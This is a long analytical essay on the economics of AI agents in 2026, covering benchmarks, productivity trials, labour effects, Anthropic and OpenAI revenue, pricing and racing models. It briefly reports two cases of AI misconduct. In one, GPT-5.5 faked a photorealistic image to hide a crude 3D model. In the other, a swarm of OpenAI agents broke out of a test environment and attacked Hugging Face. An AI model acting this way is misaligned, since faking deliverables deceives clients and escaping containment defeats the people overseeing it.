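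Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that agents' main weaknesses are inferring what the user wants, respecting unstated constraints and anticipating the long-term effects of a change. The test's prompts are therefore informal. For example, a prompt might describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part, and a thorough developer would fix both. By contrast, a task in the rival test Terminal-Bench 4.0 specifies which functions the agent can ignore and exactly how much faster its program must be than the original.

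The stricter standard also widens the gap between models. On the previous version of FrontierCode, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On the new version, Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower and Kimi K3 more than 26 points lower. Models that perform almost equally well on clearly specified tasks can differ widely when they have to work out part of the specification themselves.

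### Why the scores differ so much

There is only weak evidence that agents do worse on projects than on tasks because projects take longer. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 30% on APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law. Yet the APEX-Agents tasks take a person two hours on average, less than a third as long as GDPval's. The Center for AI Safety found that success on Remote Labor Index projects did not fall as human working time rose. Time horizons work well for software but are a poor measure of agents' ability on these projects. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

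The type of output matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, which suit models trained on text. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result, so the projects tend to involve images, video and 3D models. Agents are weaker at these, and at operating the software that produces them. They often also have to use free substitutes, because programs such as Photoshop do not run on the test's Linux computers.

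Projects also have more parts that can go wrong. One of the public examples asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. If an agent had a 74% chance of getting each of the six parts right, independently of the others, it would get all six right only 16% of the time. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a similar gap in test results, listing the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, with an average score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9%. Work that is three-quarters right can still save a professional time, but a client who wants a finished product can't use it.

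Missing context probably explains much of the low score on APEX-Agents. GDPval supplies only the relevant files, while APEX-Agents mixes them with duplicates and other clients' documents. But the designers of APEX-Agents also refined its tasks to make them harder for models, so context may not explain the whole difference in scores. None of these tests lets an agent ask the client a question, as a freelancer normally would. This could make agents look worse than they are, though they are not especially good at asking. On a Scale Labs test of whether agents notice missing information and ask about it, the best model scores 80% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

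Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index represents all computer work. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and contact with clients, and including them would probably lower the scores. It also leaves out back-end programming, and including that would probably raise them. So *p* has no single value for the whole economy, and an employer has to estimate it for each job.

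Kan, Megalaa and Patel (*GDPx*, 2026) think broad samples are a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are most valuable, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. The best model scores 12% on their own test of such fields. That score is weak evidence about the average office job, but the argument is sound for sellers, who can earn a great deal from agents that are useful in a few expensive professions and mediocre everywhere else.

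### Controlled trials of productivity

Tests measure what an agent can do alone. To learn whether it makes a person faster, researchers have to compare the same kind of work with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most taking an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

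Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The sample was small, and one participant's blog, domenic.me, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing the tasks they still thought it had saved them 20%.

The result applied to people who knew their code extremely well and used tools that are now old, mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between belief and measurement matters more today, because so much of the evidence on AI at work comes from people's own estimates of the time it saves them. Participants in this trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and their estimates were off by about 39 percentage points.

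METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but in February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable. A growing number of developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

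*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates an average speedup of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially and 25% for the developer who gained the most. This suggests that developers have some idea of which tasks to give to AI, even if they overestimate the benefit. If so, they would gain more in ordinary work, where they can choose when to use AI, than in a trial that assigns it at random.

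The refusals are also some evidence that AI helps, since people rarely insist on a tool that makes their work worse. But they do not establish that developers work faster with AI. Developers in the first trial liked it even while it slowed them down, perhaps because it made the work less tiring. Agents have improved greatly since these experiments, and a clean trial of current agents would be even harder to run.

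Faster coding also speeds up a software project by a smaller amount, because coding is only part of the work. Dubach (2026) puts that part at 25 to 35%. If everything else took as long as before, coding twice as fast would raise output by only 14 to 21%. Agents now do some of the testing and planning as well, which raises that limit, but somebody still has to decide what to build.

### Jobs and firms

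The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks whether AI is changing which jobs Americans do. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compared changes in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those that followed the arrival of personal computers and the internet. The mix had shifted slightly faster this time, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had hardly moved. The lab found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole.

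Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The August 2025 version found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them.

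These two findings are compatible. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their number would reduce total employment by about 0.26%, too little to notice in national figures.

It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company, which removes shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not a shock that makes companies stop hiring junior programmers in particular. Agents also could not have been doing these people's jobs when the decline began, because the best model then had a time horizon of a few minutes. Employers might instead have been using chatbots to get more out of senior staff, or holding back on hiring because they expected better AI. The payroll records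 alone cannot separate these explanations.

Danish data provide more direct evidence because they link individual workers' use of AI to their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Chatbots had spread widely and users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero. The study covers 2023 and 2024, before agents were very useful.

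Surveys of companies suggest broad but shallow use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Agents were less widely used. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them.

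Nearly all of this evidence describes an earlier generation of AI. When the Yale Budget Lab published its findings, the best agent could complete one in 40 freelance projects. A year later, the best could complete one in five. The studies are good evidence that chatbots and early agents did not disrupt the labour market, but much weaker evidence about the effects of the agents on sale now.

### Reconciling the tests with the economy

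Low use is enough to explain most of the gap so far. Mid-2026 estimates by Korinek and colleagues imply that AI is used in only about 1.4% of all work. If AI halved the time this work takes, total working time would fall by about 0.7%. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so economists would struggle to see the effect even if every user gained a great deal.

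Poor measurement makes the effect even harder to find. Companies rarely record how long a task took before they used AI, and the METR trial suggests that their staff's own estimates are unreliable. Measured output also misses some benefits, such as when an employee finishes early and goes home, or makes a report nicer without making it more valuable. But measurement problems can hide losses as well as gains, so they don't justify assuming that there is a large benefit.

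The reason use is so low matters more for the future. Companies may simply be slow to reorganise, as factories were with electricity. If so, the effects will grow for years even if models stop improving. Or companies may have tried agents and found that the tests overstated what they can do. The tests supply clear instructions and complete files, which someone in a real office has to prepare. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change jobs without replacing them, with workers spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, and the second would leave sellers of agents with a much smaller share of the wage bill than the agents' test scores suggest.

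Checking would be a smaller obstacle if another AI could do it, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened each deliverable in the right software and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers tuned it on older models until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human evaluators. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the work it approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom when its 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch that, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D model, and current agents are poor at operating this kind of software.

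## What customers pay for agents and who keeps the money

At the current pace, customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest sellers of AI models, nearly $120 billion a year between them. That is about 0.6% of the nearly $20 trillion the world might be paying people for computer work. Much of the money seems to come from agents, and a large part goes straight to the companies that supply computing power.

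### Revenue and run rate

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so it had to publish its accounts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the November 2 update, which added results through September. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the earlier quarters.

| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
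|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Revenue times four | $19 billion | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

AI companies usually describe their size by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion gives a run rate of $68 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). To take in $68 billion for the year, Anthropic would have to double its sales in the last quarter. If sales stayed level, the year's total would be about $50 billion.

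A fast-growing company also looks bigger if it calculates its annual run rate from a shorter, more recent period, and some companies use a single day. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate as $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI calculates this rate by adding its income from active subscriptions to a projection of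 how much customers will use its products over a year. Because part of the total is a forecast, it is less reliable than four times an actual quarter's revenue.

These growth rates have been hard to predict in either direction. Epoch AI extended both companies' past trends and expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI around August 2026, at roughly $43 billion. But Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, when OpenAI was a little above $40 billion. Anthropic had projected that its revenue would grow fourfold or less in 2026, but its revenue in the first nine months was already seven times that of all 2025. OpenAI grew by 50% between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing.

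In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They do not expect this. Either growth will slow well before then, or AI will have transformed the economy. Even the slower growth of Anthropic's third quarter, if sustained for a year, would more than quadruple its revenue.

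### Sales through cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud platforms and keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through one of these platforms, and the platform keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. Under OpenAI's method, which You and Bye describe, a company records only the $80 it receives. The profit is the same, but Anthropic's method makes reported revenue 25% larger.

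This matters a great deal for Anthropic because nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in that period (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). If all of that spending was the platforms' share, and none of their share was recorded elsewhere, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by about 19%. This would reduce its third-quarter run rate from $68 billion to $55 billion, slightly above OpenAI's $50 billion.

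In September many reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, and AI stocks fell in October on news that it was much lower (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The higher figure came from sources who said it counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026). By that method, the two companies had about the same annualized revenue at the end of the summer.

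### How much comes from agents

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish separate revenue for agents and chatbots. The most useful figure is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which went on sale in mid-2025. Futurum Group estimates that its annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's total. Anthropic does not appear to have published a later figure, and there seems to be no comparable figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If Claude Code's share stayed at 18%, it was bringing in about $12 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

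Agents as a whole probably bring in much more, because other companies build their own agents on Claude and pay Anthropic for what those agents use. Usage-based sales of all kinds made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, or about $13 billion. Some of that paid for simple jobs such as sorting documents, so agents could account for between about a fifth and about four fifths of Anthropic's revenue.

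The timing of the growth suggests the true share is towards the top of that range. Anthropic's revenue rose almost sixfold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of the company's growth.

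Agents for other office work seem to earn far less. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for something other than coding. That is less than $900 a year, under 1% of what an average American employee costs. If coding produced most of the recent growth, Anthropic will eventually need other professions to start spending the way programmers do. OpenAI says its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter, but that figure includes ordinary chatbots.

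### Five ways to charge

The simplest way to charge for an agent is a monthly subscription. Anthropic has long charged individuals $20 a month for its basic paid plan, and in April 2025 it added larger plans at $100 and $200. A flat fee is predictable for the customer but risky for the seller, because an agent that works all day can cost more to run than the fee covers, so sellers limit how much a subscriber can use.

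Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, billed by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Input can make up most of an agent's bill because the scaffold sends the model a growing record of the task at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Over 100 steps, the model reads about 5 million tokens, which costs $50 at Fable 5.1's price. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the cost to about $200. Sellers charge less for text that the model has already read. If the discount is 90%, the input for the 100-step task would cost about $6, and the output would add at most $5. At roughly $10 a task, someone on a $200 subscription would get their money's worth by running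 one such task every working day.

Customers pay for an agent's failures under both subscriptions and metered use. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds half the time, each success costs $20 on average, plus the cost of checking the work. Charging by outcome moves that risk to the seller. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a price of $0.99 for each customer question its agent Fin resolves. But Intercom also counts a question as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which could mean that the answer worked or that the customer gave up. Outcome pricing works best where success is easy to verify, which is not the case for much office work.

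A shopping agent can instead earn a commission. OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025 and reportedly charged Shopify merchants 4% of each sale. It scaled the checkout back in March 2026 and let merchants use their own. At 4%, a purchase would have to be $250 to cover an agent task that costs $10. Commissions also give the agent's seller a reason to favour merchants who pay, even when the user would do better elsewhere.

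Advertising brings in the least per task. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it reportedly charged about $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents each. At that rate, OpenAI would need to show more than 160 ads to pay for one $10 task, and people often leave an agent to work without watching the screen. Advertising can pay for short chatbot answers, which cost very little, but it is poorly suited to long agent tasks. OpenAI describes its advertising business as growing rapidly, while Anthropic sells no ads.

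### Income against costs

Anthropic roughly broke even on its operations in the first half of 2026, spending about $17 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, and staff cost $3.15 billion. Revenue has grown much faster than spending on compute, which was two and a half times revenue at the start of 2025 and 48% of revenue by the second quarter of 2026.

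Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million came mainly from two items described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. The other was $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic would have broken even if that compute had cost about 11% less.

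Headlines often give a much larger loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter. Most of it is an accounting charge that doesn't show whether selling agents is profitable. The charge comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss.

OpenAI's losses are far larger. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has about $130 billion, enough for just under three years at that rate. One likely reason for its larger losses is that it serves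 hundreds of millions of free ChatGPT users.

These totals make it hard to tell whether a typical agent task makes money. Compute, by far Anthropic's largest expense, presumably includes both training new models and running existing ones. A seller could earn a good margin on every task and still lose money overall because of the cost of training its next model. That margin would offer little reassurance, because competitors would soon overtake a seller that stopped training.

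### Who keeps the gains

In the earlier example of a $400 task and an agent that succeeds half the time, the customer could pay up to $150 for each attempt without losing money. If running the model costs the seller $6, the two sides have $144 to divide. At a price of $10, the customer keeps $140 and the seller $4, while at $100 the customer keeps $50 and the seller $94. The agent is equally useful in both cases, so revenue is a poor measure of how much an agent is worth.

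Competition has so far pushed prices towards the lower end. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks which models offer the best quality available at their price. The number of developers with at least one such model rose from two to eight in three years. Such a model usually holds its place for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaces it. The quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

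Customers' bills have not fallen as much as prices, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots. An 80% cut in the price per token leaves the cost of a task unchanged if the task takes five times as many tokens, and an agent can easily use more than that. But newer models can need fewer tokens for the same work. Anthropic says a task costs 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. At that rate, a customer would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

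Price cuts have cost Anthropic little so far. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so they explain very little of the slowdown from 144%.

Open-weight models put a more lasting limit on prices. Any cloud company can run one without paying its developer for each use, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the compute. The seller of a better closed model can charge extra only for the difference in quality. A model that raises the chance of success on a $400 task by ten percentage points is worth $40 more per attempt. On the harder version of Cognition's coding test, Opus 5.5 led the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 by at least 27 points, which would be worth about $110 per attempt on the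 same $400 task if the scores were success rates. When both models can do a task almost every time, the premium disappears. Sellers therefore earn their large margins on work that only the newest models can do, and they have to keep finding more of it.

Some customers may also be paying for Anthropic's models in order to build competing ones. Roughly $2 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between 5% and 7%, came from use that broke its rules. According to Fried, some outside experts suspect that much of this was distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

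A shortage of compute can help companies that sell agents, because a company that cannot serve all its customers has little reason to cut prices. But it also raises what they pay for compute. Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud companies would supply, and scarcity raised its compute costs in the third quarter. Chip makers and cloud companies are in a stronger position because they own what is scarce. The OECD brief cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023 and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Cloud companies can earn from the same agent twice, by renting compute to its seller and by taking a share of the sale. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

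It is less clear how well sellers can keep their customers. Customers who pay by use can leave at any time, and changing the model inside an agent can be as simple as changing one line of the scaffold. Forlini cites data suggesting that Google's Neon model gained users soon after its release in late November. The data come from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. OpenAI's revenue stalled after a single poorly received model, but this is only weak evidence that customers left, because insiders attribute the stall to existing customers not increasing their spending.

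Large employers face higher switching costs. They have to test a new agent on their own work, since public scores are a poor guide to any particular job, and check its security before giving it access to their systems. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, warns businesses about relying on one supplier. Access to a customer's data could make switching even harder, because an agent that can search years of a company's email and documents has context that a new one lacks. If that context raised its success rate on a $400 task from 50% to 70%, the agent could cost up to $80 more per attempt than an equally capable rival and still be worth choosing. This would favour companies such as Microsoft and Google, which already store many of those documents.

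In September, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, even after accounting for those who left (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Agents were improving quickly during that year, so the increase is evidence of rising demand more than of lock-in. Anthropic also depends heavily on its five largest customers, which supplied about a quarter of its revenue and are large enough to negotiate discounts or build alternatives.

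The total gain to customers may still be modest. Estimates by Korinek and colleagues imply that AI had raised American productivity by about 0.3% by mid-2026, worth roughly $90 billion a year. An estimate cited by You and Bye put the whole generative AI industry's run rate at about $175 billion in June. If half of that came from the US, American customers were paying about as much as they gained. Both figures are rough, and some of the spending went on experiments that may bring gains later. But the figures are consistent with the surveys in which most companies report no effect on productivity, and they suggest that many customers do much worse than the one in the example.

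Investors are betting that sellers will eventually keep much more. Anthropic went public in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and by December 4 its shares had risen 45%, bringing its value to about $2.2 trillion. For that value to be 20 times its annual profit, a common ratio for a large company, Anthropic would have to earn about $110 billion a year. Its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charge, was running at about $10 billion a year in the third quarter.

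## Why companies race instead of waiting

The largest AI companies have spent heavily and early, even though waiting should save money. A company that waited could copy whatever worked in its rivals' research and buy its chips later. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Companies that expect agents to be very profitable still have good reason to spend early if their share of the profits depends on how much they spend compared with their rivals.

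### How a prize draws in spending

Economists study this with a model known as a Tullock contest, in which every firm pays its own costs whether it wins or loses. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends *x*, its rivals together spend *X*, and the prize is worth *V*, the firm's expected profit is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x*

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. When *n* identical firms all do this, each spends

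*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

With four firms and a prize of $1 trillion, each firm spends $187.5 billion. Its one-in-four chance of winning is worth $250 billion, so its expected profit is $62.5 billion. Together the four firms spend $750 billion, or three quarters of the prize. Total spending would be half the prize with two firms and 90% with ten.

All four firms would do better if they agreed to halve their spending. Each would have the same chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise to about $156 billion. But if three of them kept to the agreement, the fourth could raise its spending to $249 billion and expect a profit of $221 billion. A firm that stayed out of the race would earn nothing.

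The same formula applies if the firms divide the market in proportion to their spending, so a race can happen without a single winner, as long as each firm's share depends on what it spends. If the firms split half of the prize equally regardless of spending and competed for the rest, each would spend only $94 billion.

Firms spend even less when rivals can copy the winner cheaply, because each firm's spending depends on how much more it would earn by winning than by losing. Suppose copying cuts the winner's income from $1 trillion to $400 billion and lets each of the three losers earn $200 billion. The four firms still earn $1 trillion in total, but winning is now worth only $200 billion more than losing, so each firm spends $37.5 billion. The incentive to race therefore depends heavily on how long a lead lasts.

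### Spending and commitments

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Investors are uneasy about the plan. The Chinese news service 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) reports that it helped wipe almost $500 billion off Alphabet's value in one day in October, and that the company now spends more cash than it generates, after years of generating a surplus.

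OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and its spending is quadrupling each year. Nolan reports that Anthropic's November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spending that much at the third quarter's rate would take more than 22 years, so the commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects to keep growing very fast.

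In a contest between four equal firms for a prize worth about $4.8 trillion, each would spend $895 billion. If agents captured a tenth of American pay for computer work, they would earn $1.1 trillion a year, which would add up to that prize in less than five years. The commitments are therefore consistent with believing that the prize is very large, but they are not evidence that it is.

These totals are only roughly comparable to the contest model, which covers a whole contest, whereas Alphabet's $205 billion covers a single year. Much of the money also pays for things other than the race. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to customers. Part of Anthropic's commitments will also pay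 for running models for customers, which should bring in revenue as the money is spent.

Data centres also keep some of their value when their owner falls behind. Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another from Elon Musk's xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Being able to recover some of the money makes racing less risky, which encourages firms to spend more. If every firm in the four-firm example could recover half of its spending whatever happened, each would spend twice as much.

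Waiting to rent chips would also have cost a company more in early 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that the price of compute, which usually falls, rose by 30% in four months. Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals in the third quarter show why a company might prefer to commit years in advance, even without knowing how much compute it will need.

Spending cannot keep growing at this pace for long. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to quadruple their compute each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

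Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, describes the AI buildout as a bet on AI that makes better AI and admits that current revenue cannot justify it, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

### When safety costs speed

A company can also try to get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

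Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of finishing first rises by *ε*/*μ*, and finishing first is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the cost balance at

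*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that number is above one. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *μ* set at 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Four teams, *e* = 1 | Four teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no one's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
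| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 60% | 36% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 61% | 39% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to give up enough safety to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If its lead in capability is *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, so it takes more risk when the race is close. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

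However, adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. When enmity and *μ* are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. AI companies see each other's test scores at every release, which puts them closer to the bottom row of the table than the top, although they know less about each other's unreleased models.

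The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster and that only the winner can cause one. A real company can do harm long before anyone wins. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The model also assigns each team's capability at random, while real companies buy much of theirs. Armstrong and colleagues list further refinements, such as letting the level of enmity vary between teams.

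Safety also doesn't always slow a company down. A reader's comment on *AI arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, suggests that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. This is clearly true of agents, since an employer will pay more for one that doesn't delete files by mistake. But competition rewards only safety that customers can see, so an agent that behaves well in ordinary use but would fail badly in a rare situation sells just as well as one that would handle both.

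People inside the companies describe much the same pressure. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed the statement *Pacing the frontier*, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The signers say that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to the text reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this argument circular, but it could still persuade each company, because no company can stop its rivals from building the systems it wants to defend against.

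After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI voluntarily paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In August it found early signs that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted where researchers could run it. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. The episode shows that a leading company will accept a short delay after a serious incident, but it is much weaker evidence that one would accept a long delay before anything had gone wrong.

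### The research feedback loop

In the contest model, imitation makes racing less worthwhile, but the research feedback loop could make it more worthwhile. If a company's best model speeds up its research, the company gets its next model sooner, and that model speeds up research further. A small lead could then grow until rivals could no longer catch up.

Companies can use a model before they release it, which gives them a head start. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. He said it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) quotes him and asks whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to competitors.

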